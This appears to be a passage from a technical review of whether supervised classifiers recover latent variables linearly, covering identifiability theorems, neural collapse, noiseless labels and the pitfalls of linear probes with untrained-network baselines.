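In the drawing program, an optimal encoder with three features could output position, roundness and any third feature, with weight vectors (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If size s is independent of the other two variables and distributed symmetrically around zero, a linear probe for size has an R² of 1 when the third feature is s and 0 when it is s². Probes for position and roundness have an R² of 1 in both cases.

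Size is thus a latent variable that the theorem doesn't guarantee, and the same goes for any direction on which the labels do not depend. Zhou and Klindt's simulations contain an example with 16 latent variables, an effective dimension of 8 and no spare features. An ordinary linear fit recovered about half of the variance of the latent variables, as one would expect from n'/n = 8/16. (They recover the rest by assuming that few latent variables are active at once, which belongs to a later section.)

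Zhou and Klindt state in their theorem that the head's weight matrix sends ν(z) exactly to zero, and they justify this by saying that an optimal head is centred. But the loss does not require the head to be centred. With the weight vectors (1, 5) and (0, 5), for example, the second feature has weight 5 in both logits, so it cancels in the softmax and the head ignores it even though its weights are not zero. To find the directions a trained head ignores, one should therefore first subtract the average weight vector from each weight vector.

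They also describe the free part as having m − n' dimensions, which is true only if the head uses no more directions than the task needs. A spare feature can vary freely only if it has the same weight for every class. Suppose there is one latent variable z, and the three true logits are 0, z and 2z. A network with the weight vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1) gets the probabilities right only if h₁ = z and 2h₁ + h₂ = 2z, so its second feature must be zero for every picture.

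Leaving the latent variables out of this result gives Marconato and colleagues' result for two models of different width. If we treat the true process as one of those models, its effective complexity is n'.

### Fewer features than necessary

Now give the network a single feature and let the true logits be −p for squares, s for rounded squares and p for discs. The effective dimension is 2, so no encoder can get all the probabilities right. Suppose the head has the weights −1, 0 and 1 for the three classes. The best feature value for a picture is then the one that gives the correct difference between the probabilities of "disc" and "square". For an object at position 1, it depends on the size:

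| Size | True P(disc) − P(square) | Best feature value |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The first increase in size lowers the feature by 0.44 and the second, equally large, lowers it by 0.66, so the feature is not a linear function of position and size. The encoder is nonlinear because it has only one number to represent the effect of two variables.

Theorem 4.2, proved by contradiction, generalizes this. If m is smaller than n' and the latent vectors fill a region of latent space with a continuous, positive density, the optimal encoder is "generically nonlinear".

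1. Suppose that a linear encoder Az and some head are optimal. A flexible encoder can change its output near one value of z and leave the rest alone, so no such local change may lower the loss. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the average weight vector under the predicted probabilities must equal the average under the true ones, at every z in the region.
2. A has fewer than n' rows, so it sends some direction ξ to zero. If we move along ξ, the features and the predictions stay the same. The average weight vector is therefore a constant k along this line.
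3. The true probabilities do change. At a distance t along the line they are proportional to a_c·exp(t·w*_c·ξ), with positive constants a_c. Step 1 then requires Σ_c (w_c − k)·a_c·exp(t·w*_c·ξ) = 0 for every t in an interval. Exponentials with different rates are linearly independent, so if the rates w*_c·ξ all differ, every w_c equals k.
4. A head with identical weight vectors gives every class the probability 1/K for every picture. Even a single linear feature can do better than that, so the classifier was not optimal.

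Zhou and Klindt carry out steps 2 and 3 only at points where Az = 0, so they also require the region to contain such points. They mistakenly say that it does for generic A when the latent variables are non-negative. If one row of A has only positive entries, Az is never zero for positive z. But the theorem does not need points where Az = 0, because the argument works along any line on which Az is constant.

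The word "generically" matters more, because step 3 fails when several classes share a rate. This can happen when labels combine the answers to separate questions, which is not unusual. Suppose the labels are "large disc", "small disc", "large square" and "small square", where size alone determines the odds of large against small, and roundness alone determines the odds of disc against square. The effective dimension is 2, but if the two variables are independent and symmetric about zero, and roundness has only a weak effect, the best single feature is size itself, which is linear in the latent variables.

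Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold in a simulation with eight latent variables, 64 classes and n' = 8. They compared a linear encoder with a multilayer perceptron (three hidden layers of 128 units), each with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 features. They drew the latent vectors from an exponential distribution, a Gaussian, or a uniform distribution on a sphere, and ran every combination with ten random seeds. With fewer than eight features, the perceptron's predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the linear encoder's in every setting, and the gap shrank as the number of features approached eight. With eight or ten features, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities was close to zero for both encoders. The result also held for the sphere, which Theorem 4.2 doesn't cover because a sphere has no interior.

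The simulation was easier than training on pictures. Both encoders received z directly, so they had no generator to invert, and they trained on the exact class probabilities instead of single labels. All eight directions also mattered equally in W*. If some had mattered only slightly, a network could have left those out with little effect on the divergence, and the threshold would probably have been less sharp. Zhou and Klindt report the divergence but not the R² of a linear fit. The sweep therefore shows that bending the features lowers the divergence when there are too few of them, but it doesn't show how much worse a probe would perform.

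### The count for ImageNet

The differences between K weight vectors span at most K − 1 directions, which gives the following limits for some common networks.

| Network | Features | Classes | Directions the head can read | Directions it must ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | At most 999 | At least 1,049 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | At most 768 | Possibly none |
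| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | At most 9 | At least 503 |
| ResNet-18 with two labels | 512 | 2 | 1 | 511 |

More than half of ResNet-50's feature space therefore falls outside the theorem, whatever photographs are used. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, can meet the diversity condition. Shin and Kim (2026) make the same count in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* and note that the transformer's head can span all 768 feature dimensions. The theorem still needs the full list of log-odds. Shin and Kim add that the highest class probability, which engineers often use as a measure of confidence, responds to small changes in only one direction in that space at any given point.

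A network can also have too few features. The effective dimension n' of ImageNet's labels could be anything up to 999. The number of classes doesn't determine it, because many classes may differ along the same few directions. ResNet-50 has enough features for any of these values, but ViT-B/16 has too few if n' is above 768, in which case Theorem 4.2 applies to it.

The feature directions that real networks ignore when classifying still contain information about the input. The clearest example is in *i-RevNet* (2018), which describes an image classifier with invertible layers, so its features retain the information in the picture. On a task with 100 classes, its accuracy fell significantly only when the experimenters kept 200 or fewer of the leading principal components of its features. The remaining directions held a great deal of information about the picture that the task did not need.

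The features of ordinary networks also vary in these directions. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) reports that, in classifiers trained on versions of CIFAR where some classes are rare, the rare classes often scatter more widely in the ignored directions than the common ones do. For networks trained without labels, *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) splits the features into a part that a final linear layer uses and a part that it ignores. On every dataset except ImageNet, the ignored part worked better for later tasks than the output of that layer. These results are a reason to expect ν to be present, but they don't show whether it is linear in anything.

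### What predictions can tell us about features

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, June 2026) addresses the more general question of which properties of a network's features follow from its predictions. It fixes a class of admissible pairs of encoder and head, and defines a fibre as the set of all pairs in this class that make the same predictions. Predictions determine a property of the features exactly when the property is the same for all pairs within each fibre. If two pairs in one fibre differ in the property, we can't tell from predictions which pair we have.

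The proof is short because the criterion nearly restates the definition of identifiability for features. The criterion is useful mainly for its examples. The main negative example appends an arbitrary quantity q(x) to the features and gives it zero weight in the head, so the predictions do not change even though the features now contain q(x). If such feature-head pairs are admissible, we cannot establish from predictions that the features are free of irrelevant information or that they stay the same when the image is mirrored.

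Sevetlidis did this with trained networks. One was a ResNet-18 that predicts with 93% accuracy whether a face in the CelebA collection is smiling. He appended each of the 39 other annotated attributes in turn, and a linear probe for that attribute reached an AUC of 1.000 each time. (The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random picture with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) In another test, on the OfficeHome collection of objects in four visual styles, appending the style raised a probe's accuracy from 66.7% to 100%. Sevetlidis notes that such gains are guaranteed by construction.

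The probes' results before the change are more informative. The smiling classifier has two labels, so its predictions constrain only one of the 512 feature directions. Yet the probe's AUC on the original features was 0.949 for "male", 0.973 for eyeglasses and 0.680 for big lips. Smiling may be correlated with some of these attributes, but a single log-odds value is unlikely to encode all of them. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the information in the other 511 directions.

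Sevetlidis's main positive example is a class of injective heads, which never give two different feature vectors the same output. With such a head, mirroring the picture leaves the features unchanged exactly when it leaves the predictions unchanged. A softmax head is injective on the whole feature space if and only if the differences between its weight vectors span that space. So the diversity condition on the head, which ViT-B/16 can meet and ResNet-50 cannot, also makes properties like this mirror invariance identifiable.

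This removes the apparent conflict with Theorem 4.1, according to which predictions do determine features up to a linear map. The appended quantity q(x) is simply a case of ν. It can add information to the features but cannot remove the part Az, because the head needs that part to produce the log-odds. Some properties are therefore constant on the fibres even when others vary:

| Property of the features | Linear softmax head of any width | Head that spans the feature space |
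|---|---|---|
| A probe can recover a given weighted sum of the log-odds | Determined (always true) | Determined (always true) |
| No probe can recover the picture's background | Not determined | Determined |
| Mirroring the picture leaves the features unchanged | Not determined | Determined |
| One feature measures position by itself | Not determined | Not determined |

The first row depends on the head being linear. Sevetlidis's framework allows any head, including one that takes the cube root of a feature before computing the logits. One pair could then have p³ as a feature where another has p and still make the same predictions, so even the linear part would no longer be identifiable. The criterion also doesn't involve the true latent variables, which enter Theorem 4.1 only through the log-linear posterior.

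*All or None*, by Marconato and colleagues, proves the same kind of constancy for language models. Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in every model with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that a linear probe can separate the texts where the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those where it would answer "no".

Where a fibre is too large, a rule that selects one of its members can compensate. In Theorem 4.1, ν(z) is perpendicular to Az, so it only makes the feature vector longer. Among optimal encoders with the same A, the one with the shortest feature vectors therefore has ν = 0. Training may or may not favour that encoder, and Sevetlidis's last experiment suggests the choice of training method matters. He trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds, then tested how well a probe could read the background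 (water or land) from the features. With ordinary training, the networks were 87.7% accurate on the birds and the probe was 88.7% accurate on the background. With a narrow bottleneck, accuracy on the birds was similar, at 88.3%, but the probe's accuracy on the background was only 82.1%.

These networks did not make identical predictions, so they do not belong to the same fibre. Their predictions may also depend on the background. The ordinary networks were right only 59.0% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background, and a probe could have recovered some of the background from the log-odds alone.

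## Does recovery survive imperfect training and labels without noise?

The recovery theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no real training run has. Whether a nearly optimal classifier has features that are nearly linear in the true latent variables depends largely on how certain the labels are.

### Nearly equal predictions, different features

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their features stay far from linearly related. For example, two models could each have four classes and two features. In each model, the class vectors have length ρ and point in the four compass directions, and every picture's feature vector has length 1 and points the same way as its class vector. The second model swaps the directions of two of the classes.

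| Direction | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| East | Cats | Cats |
| North | Dogs | Ships |
| West | Ships | Dogs |
| South | Trucks | Trucks |

No linear map turns the first model's features into the second's. Such a map would have to send east to east, and therefore west to west, but the ships are in the west in the first model and in the north in the second. The two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean is 0.5.

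For a picture of a cat, the first model's logits are ρ for cat, 0 for dog, −ρ for ship and 0 for truck. The second model swaps the logits of dog and ship. If ρ = 10, the probability of "cat" is 0.9999 in both models. The log-odds of dog against ship are 10 in the first model and −10 in the second, but each of these labels has a probability of at most about 0.000045 in either model. The divergence between the models is 0.033 at ρ = 5 and 0.00045 at ρ = 10. It keeps falling as ρ grows, while the features do not change.

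The general proof uses the same effect. The divergence is a sum over labels of p·ln(p/p′). As ρ grows, both probabilities for the most likely label tend to 1, so its term vanishes. For any other label, the logarithm grows at most in proportion to ρ while p shrinks exponentially, so its term vanishes too. The construction works for two or more features and at least one more class than features. Nielsen and colleagues also simulated pairs of this kind, raising ρ from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

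If each input has only one possible label, the cross-entropy loss of both models also tends to zero. Two networks can therefore fit such data almost perfectly and still have unrelated features.

The construction works best when the classes form separate clusters. If pictures of dogs shaded gradually into pictures of ships, moving the clusters apart would split the feature space at the boundary. Nielsen and colleagues note that if both encoders in their formal construction are injective, one of them must be discontinuous. Their proof also doesn't fully justify the step from single pictures to the average. If the features were spread evenly up to a boundary between classes, the pictures within about 1/ρ of it would each contribute a divergence of order ρ, and the average would not vanish. Well-separated clusters are still enough to prove the theorem, because it only requires that such pairs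 exist.

These differences barely affect the divergence because it weights each error in a log-probability by the probability of the label. Underestimating a small probability p by a factor of e adds about 0.37p to the divergence. In the weather-vane example with three kinds of weather, no true probability is below 0.024, so this error would add about 0.009 at the least likely label. At a probability of 0.000045, it would add 0.000017. A small divergence from the truth is therefore good evidence for recovery if every class has an appreciable probability, but poor evidence if the labels are nearly certain.

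### A stricter distance between predictions

Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that ignores how probable the labels are.

1. For each label y, compute the standard deviation, over inputs, of the model's log-odds of y against a reference label. Divide log P(y | x) by it.
2. Take the difference between the two models' results and compute its standard deviation over inputs. Do the same for the reference label, using the same divisors.
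3. Repeat both steps with inputs and labels exchanged.
4. The distance is the largest of the resulting numbers. (Two further terms with a tiny weight make it a proper metric.)

To measure how much two models' features differ, they standardise M of the log-odds from each model and compute the matrix of covariances between the two sets. The dissimilarity is one minus the average singular value of this matrix. It is 0 when a rotation or reflection turns one standardised set into the other, in which case an invertible affine map relates the features. They apply the same measure to the class vectors and keep the larger of the two values.

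Their theorem states that if the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of features. Each log-odds is a difference of two log-probabilities, so the difference between the models' standardised log-odds has a standard deviation of at most 2ε. Adding up the effect over all M log-odds gives the bound.

The dissimilarity of two unrelated models is about 1, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M). This limit is 0.25 for two features but less than 0.001 for 512. The two CIFAR-10 networks that arranged truck images differently were at a distance of about 1.55, far above these limits. The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to one model's features until the distance reached 0.25, the dissimilarity stayed below 0.1, while the bound allowed values up to 1.

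Nielsen and colleagues trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 with two features, ten with three and ten with five. Some pairs of networks had almost the same test loss but quite different features, and others had different losses but similar features. In all ten networks with two features, cats lay next to dogs and automobiles next to trucks, but airplanes lay next to birds in only five. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating very similar classes would raise the loss, while other classes can sit in several equally good positions. They also describe these networks as close in divergence, but a divergence of 1.1 is too large for the networks' predictions to count as nearly equal.

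### Labels without noise

Suppose that in the drawing program discs always appear at positions between 1 and 2, and squares always between −2 and −1. The position then determines the label with certainty. Let the margin s be the model's log-odds in favour of the correct label. The loss on a picture is

−ln P(correct label | x) = ln(1 + e^−s)

The loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Doubling the class vectors doubles every margin, so any classifier that labels every picture correctly can still lower its loss. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no global minimiser and the recovery theorem does not apply. Its central equation would require the network's finite log-odds to equal true log-odds that are infinite.

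Classifiers that come close to zero loss need not share their features either. A single feature could equal the position p, its cube, or only its sign, and in each case a large enough head brings the loss as near to zero as one likes. The sign contains no information about where a disc lies within its range. (With positions spread evenly over the two ranges, a linear probe on the sign still has an R² of 0.96 over all pictures, because most of the variance lies between the classes. Among the discs alone its R² is 0.)

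The assumptions of Reizinger and colleagues exclude noiseless labels. A von Mises-Fisher density is positive everywhere on the sphere, so any picture could have come from any class. The log-linear posterior also excludes noiseless labels, because a softmax of finite logits never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Carefully labelled photographs of cats and trucks are probably closer to the noiseless case than to one where any picture could belong to any class.

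### One label per picture

A finite training set has the same problem even when the true probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1. When the weather vane points north, snow is likely but not certain, so even a perfect classifier has an expected loss of about 0.53 on such a photograph. But the wind never blows from exactly the same direction on two days, so each photograph appears in the training set only once, with a single label, which therefore has probability 1 given that photograph in the training data.

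A flexible enough network can fit each label separately and push the training loss towards zero, so the loss usually has no minimiser on a finite training set either. If the training loss on many north-pointing photographs is far below 0.53, the network has moved away from the optimum that the theorem describes.

More photographs help if the network is too inflexible to treat neighbouring directions differently, because it must average over their labels. Collecting many labels for each photograph and training on their frequencies also helps. This is feasible when annotators supply the labels, but impossible when the label is a single day's weather.

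### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to features when training continues after the network has fitted practically every training label. They trained 480 networks on seven image collections, using three architectures, weight decay and no data augmentation. Four properties emerged as training went on:

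- The features of all training pictures in a class move towards their class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of K classes. Three classes form an equilateral triangle.
- The weight vectors become proportional to these centred class means.
- The classifier comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the picture's features.

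The first property conflicts most directly with recovery. If every disc has the same features, no probe can tell where a disc is. For the weather vane, the last three properties don't interfere with recovery. The classifier with features z and weight vectors 2v_c already satisfies them, since its class means are 120° apart, its weight vectors point along them, and it picks the nearest mean. But if the features also collapsed, a linear probe could predict only the average direction for each kind of weather, and its R² on the training photographs would be about 0.49 instead of 1.

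With more classes, the second property can also conflict with recovery. If 100 classes depend on five latent variables, the features of an optimal classifier vary in only five directions that affect the head's output. Fully collapsed class means would span 99 dimensions and all be equally far apart, so the features would no longer show which classes are similar.

### How complete is the collapse?

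Neural collapse is often far from complete on hard tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in the original experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST but more than 1 on the subsampled version of ImageNet. The paper also lists strong data augmentation, which those experiments left out, as an obstacle to collapse.

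*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested for collapse in training runs of standard length, using a ResNet-50 on two image datasets (Waterbirds and CelebA) and the language model BERT on two text datasets. It found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four. Within-class variation fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

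The optimiser matters too. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares six optimisers in more than 3,900 training runs on small images. It concludes that collapse does not emerge with AdamW, a common optimiser that shrinks the weights directly, but does with Adam, which adds the weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it. But in a ResNet9 trained on pictures of clothing, the paper's measure of within-class variation fell by 97.2% with AdamW, compared with 99.5% with Adam and 99.3% with plain stochastic gradient descent.

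AdamW failed mainly on the other properties and on a new test of whether the weight vectors add up to zero. That sum doesn't affect predictions. Losing 97% of the relative variation within classes is still a problem for anyone who wants to read positions from the features, although a probe can sometimes use even small remaining differences.

Another difficulty is that the usual measure of collapse counts variation in feature directions that the classifier ignores. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points this out and instead weights the variation by the classifier's geometry. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the classifier ignores nearly all feature directions, so the network could appear uncollapsed even if the part of its features that the theorem covers has collapsed.

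Collapse on training pictures may not extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test data. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap in within-class variance between the training set and the whole population shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training pictures per class. Such bounds usually depend on the network's flexibility, so they may be too loose to be useful for a network that can memorise its training set.

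The evidence on whether collapse is useful is mixed. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy and robustness improved while the features collapsed. The 2022 study found several settings in which more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on test data and after transfer to a new task. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which collapse improved transfer. These findings may be compatible, since tight clusters could help when the new task also involves telling classes apart, and hurt when it concerns something that varies within the old classes, such as an object's position.

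### Can regularisation restore the optimum?

Label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the observed label to the others. With two classes and targets of 0.95 and 0.05, the best log-odds for the observed label are ln 19, or 2.94, so a finite minimiser exists again. But if the labels are noiseless, every disc must have these same log-odds for its observed label, wherever the disc is. The features must then be constant within each class in every direction the head uses, so the minimiser is collapsed. If the true probabilities are soft, smoothing distorts the log-odds nonlinearly, as it does in DIET.

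Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If the penalty on a margin s is 0.005s², the sum of loss and penalty is lowest at a margin of about 3.4. With noiseless labels, this optimum also tends to be collapsed. Suppose two pictures of discs have margins of 5 and 15, giving an average loss of 0.0034. Replacing both feature vectors with their average makes both margins 10 and lowers the average loss to 0.000045. The length of the average vector is at most the average length of the original two, so a penalty on feature length would also favour the change.

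This argument assumes that each picture's features can be adjusted freely, a simplification called the unconstrained features model. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues fit the argument. Stronger weight decay produced more collapse, and they argue that training runs of realistic length do not collapse without weight decay. The argument fails with soft labels and unlimited data, because two photographs that show different wind directions have different label probabilities for the network to match. In that case, a weak penalty shifts the optimum only slightly.

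Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted every label. Of the three, it has the strongest case when the true probabilities are soft. The loss on held-out pictures estimates the expected loss on the whole population, which exceeds its minimum by exactly the average divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Stopping when the held-out loss is lowest therefore selects the network from the training run whose predicted probabilities are roughly the most accurate. But the minimum is unknown, so one cannot tell how much divergence remains. If some labels are very improbable, the rearranged clusters of Nielsen and colleagues can occur even when the divergence is small.

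### What gradient descent reaches

With noiseless labels, there is no optimum for gradient descent to reach, and what it does instead is partly understood. According to *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023), the margin between classes keeps growing during the last phase of training until the features have reached their class centres. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that for well-separated data, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) leads to approximate collapse within classes. The test error also shrinks as the number of training pictures grows. A network can thus classify new pictures very well after losing most of the information that distinguishes members of the same class.

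You can't tell from the training loss how far collapse has gone. Zhao and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in momentum, which controls how strongly earlier gradients influence each step. The networks reached almost the same training loss but differed considerably in their measures of collapse.

For soft labels an optimum exists, but none of these results shows that gradient descent finds it on a finite training set. Reizinger and colleagues prove what the features would look like at the optimum, and Nielsen and colleagues conclude that such theorems may need additional assumptions to guarantee similar features in practice. One plausible assumption is that every class keeps a probability well above zero for every picture, since large errors in the log-odds then raise the loss substantially.

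## Do trained image classifiers bear the theory out?

Reizinger and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated data, computer-drawn pictures with known latent variables, and photographs. The theorem makes a definite prediction only for the simulated data, though they count all three experiments as support. The experiments on pictures and photographs rely on linear probes, which often succeed even when the features are not linear in the latent variables.

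### Simulated latent variables

In the simulation, Reizinger and colleagues drew latent vectors from clusters on a sphere, passed them through an artificial generator and trained a classifier to predict each vector's class from the generator's output. They then used R² to measure how well a linear function of the classifier's features predicted the latent vectors.

| Setting | R² |
|---|---|
| 5 latent variables | 99.8% |
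| 10 latent variables | 97.2% |
| 20 latent variables | 82.1% |
| Concentration κ = 50 | 65.5% |
| Normal distributions within classes | 99.6% |
| Laplace distributions within classes | 85.4% |

An R² near 1 is strong evidence that h is affine when there are as many features as latent variables, as in the theorem's setting. Suppose d features predict d latent variables exactly, so that z = B f(x) + c. If z varies in all d directions, the matrix B must be invertible, so f(x) = B⁻¹(z − c) and h is affine. In the first section's example, a probe could read the position p perfectly even though h was not linear, because there were two features, p and p³, for one variable. Lower scores are much weaker evidence. A single cubic feature has an R² of 0.84, so a score of 82.1% is compatible with a good deal of distortion.

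The theorem holds for any number of latent variables as long as the class vectors span the latent space, so it doesn't predict the fall at 20 dimensions. The most likely cause is the training. A finite sample covers a 20-dimensional latent space much more thinly than a 5-dimensional one, and the generator is probably harder for the encoder to invert.

The theorem doesn't exclude κ = 50 either, but such concentrated classes make the labels nearly certain. At the centre of one class, the log-odds of that class over one whose vector is at right angles to its own equal κ. With κ = 50, the other class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so a nearly optimal classifier can have features that are far from linear in the latent variables, as in the last section.

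The score of 65.5% is too low to be explained by collapse within the classes alone. With five latent variables and evenly spread classes, about 92% of the variance of z would lie between the classes, so features that kept only the correct class centres would still have an R² of about 0.92. The network seems to have arranged the clusters wrongly as well. Its score may even be no better than that of the raw observations, which scored between 62% and 68% in similar simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues.

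The last two rows of the table fit the log-linear version of the theorem. When the classes are round Gaussians of equal width, the log-odds are linear in the latent variables, so the features should be linear in them too. With Laplace distributions, the log-odds curve and flatten out away from the class centres, so the features should also be nonlinear in the latent variables.

Wrong labels, which Reizinger and colleagues study in an ablation, also make the log-odds nonlinear in the latent variables. Suppose that in the weather-vane example someone replaces 10% of the labels with one of the three kinds of weather picked at random. The log-odds of snow against rain then fall from 3.46 to 2.62 when the vane points north, and from 1.73 to 1.07 when it points 30° north of east. Before the change, the log-odds were 3.464·z₂, so the second value was half the first because z₂ was half as large.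 Afterwards, the second value is about 41% of the first. The distortion is worse when the classes barely overlap, because nearly all of the probability of the less likely labels then comes from random errors.

### Pictures of shapes

The second experiment used DisLib, a benchmark for disentanglement in which the latent variables of every picture are known. Reizinger and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron and a ResNet-18 on simple classification tasks. They then measured how well linear predictions from the features, and from the raw pixels, correlated with each latent variable.

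In Shapes3D, which shows a coloured object in a coloured room, the correlation for azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle) rose from 0.04 with pixels to 0.93 with a trained network. The angle covers only a limited range, so it never wraps around a full circle. In dSprites, which shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, the correlation for horizontal position rose from 0.92 to 0.99.

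The two pixel scores differ so much because of how the pictures are made. In dSprites, multiplying each pixel by its column, counted from the middle, and adding up the results gives the object's position times its area. If all objects had the same area, position would be exactly linear in the pixels. With the six sizes in dSprites, and ignoring differences in area between the shapes, the weighted sum still has a correlation of 0.92 with position, so a classifier had little nonlinearity to remove. In Shapes3D, changing the angle moves the edges in the picture, but whether a given pixel becomes lighter or darker depends on the randomly chosen colours. These effects largely cancel across pictures, which probably explains why a linear map of the pixels fails to recover the angle.

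The theorem doesn't predict the impressive rise for azimuth. In dSprites the label is one of three shapes, and each shape appears equally often at every position and size, so the label carries no information about either and an optimal classifier could discard both. Three classes can also constrain at most two feature directions, and horizontal position, vertical position and size would need three. The shape is usually clear from the picture, so the labels are practically noiseless and the loss has no minimiser.

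Reizinger and colleagues don't give the number of classes for each dataset in the benchmark, but more classes would not help by themselves. Shapes3D has four object shapes. Cars3D, another standard dataset of this kind, has 183 car models, which would be plenty, but it shows every model from the same set of angles, so a car's model still gives no information about the angle.

Nevertheless, according to the abstract, "simple classification tasks recover latent structures up to linear transformations". The correlations show that the networks kept information about variables they didn't need, in a form that a linear probe could read. That is interesting, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

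One could test the theorem on the same pictures by relabeling them. One could, for example, choose ten class vectors with entries for horizontal position, vertical position and size, compute the softmax probabilities for each picture, and draw its label at random from those probabilities. The log-linear posterior would then hold by construction. Under the theorem, the part of the features the head uses should be linear in these three variables.

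*DSReg* (2026) comes close to such a test in one respect, because it uses rendered pictures with eight known latent variables. A linear fit had an R² of 0.918 on one set of pictures and 0.924 on another. However, its encoders learned without class labels, so the scores are for a different training method.

### Why a linear probe can succeed when h is not linear

If h is linear and invertible, a linear probe can recover every latent variable. But when there are more features than latent variables, a linear probe can recover them all even if h is not linear. Suppose an untrained layer has the two features max(p, 0) and max(−p, 0), where p is the object's position. Their difference is p, so a linear probe for position has an R² of 1, but h is not linear because each feature has a kink at p = 0.

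The sum of the two features is |p|, so a second probe could recover the distance from the centre just as perfectly. That probe would have failed if h had been linear in p, because no linear function of p predicts |p| better than the mean of |p| does when positions are spread symmetrically around zero. Experimenters can therefore check the first probe's result by also probing for nonlinear functions of the latent variable. If those probes succeed too, the first probe's success is not evidence that h is linear.

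*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), a paper on a method for training encoders without labels, calls a linear h "a necessary condition for linear probes to work". By the argument about the matrix B above, this is true for exact recovery when there are as many features as latent variables, but the layer with two features shows that it is false for wider networks.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why wide networks are easy to probe. Each feature of a random network is a random nonlinear function of the latent variables z, and a weighted sum of many such functions can approximate almost any smooth function. So with enough random features, a linear probe can recover z as accurately as one likes, even though the network has learned nothing.

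Experiments are needed to find how many features an untrained network must have for a linear probe to work well. Kutluozen and colleagues drew two latent variables uniformly from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, then through a small network with random weights. With about 100 features, a linear probe on this untrained network had an R² close to 1, as high as on a trained one. Many image classifiers have 500 to 2,000 features, but images depend on many more than two variables, so linear probes usually do worse on untrained classifiers than this example suggests.

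### What to compare a probe with

The obvious remedy is to fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same architecture. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) did this in *What shapes feature representations?* with two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In one of their datasets, each picture shows a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A linear decoder identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, compared with 4.3% by guessing. In another dataset, which combines shapes, textures and colours, the decoder identified the colour perfectly from both untrained networks.

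Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to classify one property and tested whether they could still decode the others. The trained property became easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at its ceiling. Properties unrelated to the label became harder to decode than before training, but accuracy stayed above chance. This is roughly what we would expect if training on labels only partly removes information that isn't needed to predict them.

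Their finding matters for the dSprites result, because position is unrelated to shape there. The benchmark experiment of Reizinger and colleagues includes raw pixels as a baseline but no untrained network, so we can't tell whether training on shapes raised the correlation for position to 0.99 or whether an untrained ResNet-18 would have scored even higher. Kutluozen and colleagues found that a pretrained image model and its untrained counterpart did equally well in linear decoding on Shapes3D, but on dSprites the pretrained model had an R² of 0.42 and the untrained one 0.16. These models were transformers that had not been trained on either dataset, so the results may not carry over to a ResNet-18 trained on dSprites.

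Architecture also affects what information can reach the last layer. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so moving an object moves the filter's responses without otherwise changing them. ResNet-18 then averages the responses over the whole picture, which would remove all information about position if the picture had no borders. The remaining information about position comes largely from the edges, where the network pads the picture with zeros. A multilayer perceptron has a separate weight for every pixel and doesn't lose position in this way. Two architectures may therefore give different probe results for reasons unrelated to their labels or to how well they were trained.

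Even with the right baseline, the choice of probe settings can change the result. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, on rendered scenes. Their probe used ridge regression, which penalises large weights. With a fixed penalty, the average R² for object positions was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained one. But a fixed penalty lowers the untrained model's score more, because its features vary less and so need larger weights. When cross-validation chose the penalty, the untrained model reached 0.66, so using only the fixed penalty would have exaggerated the effect of training.

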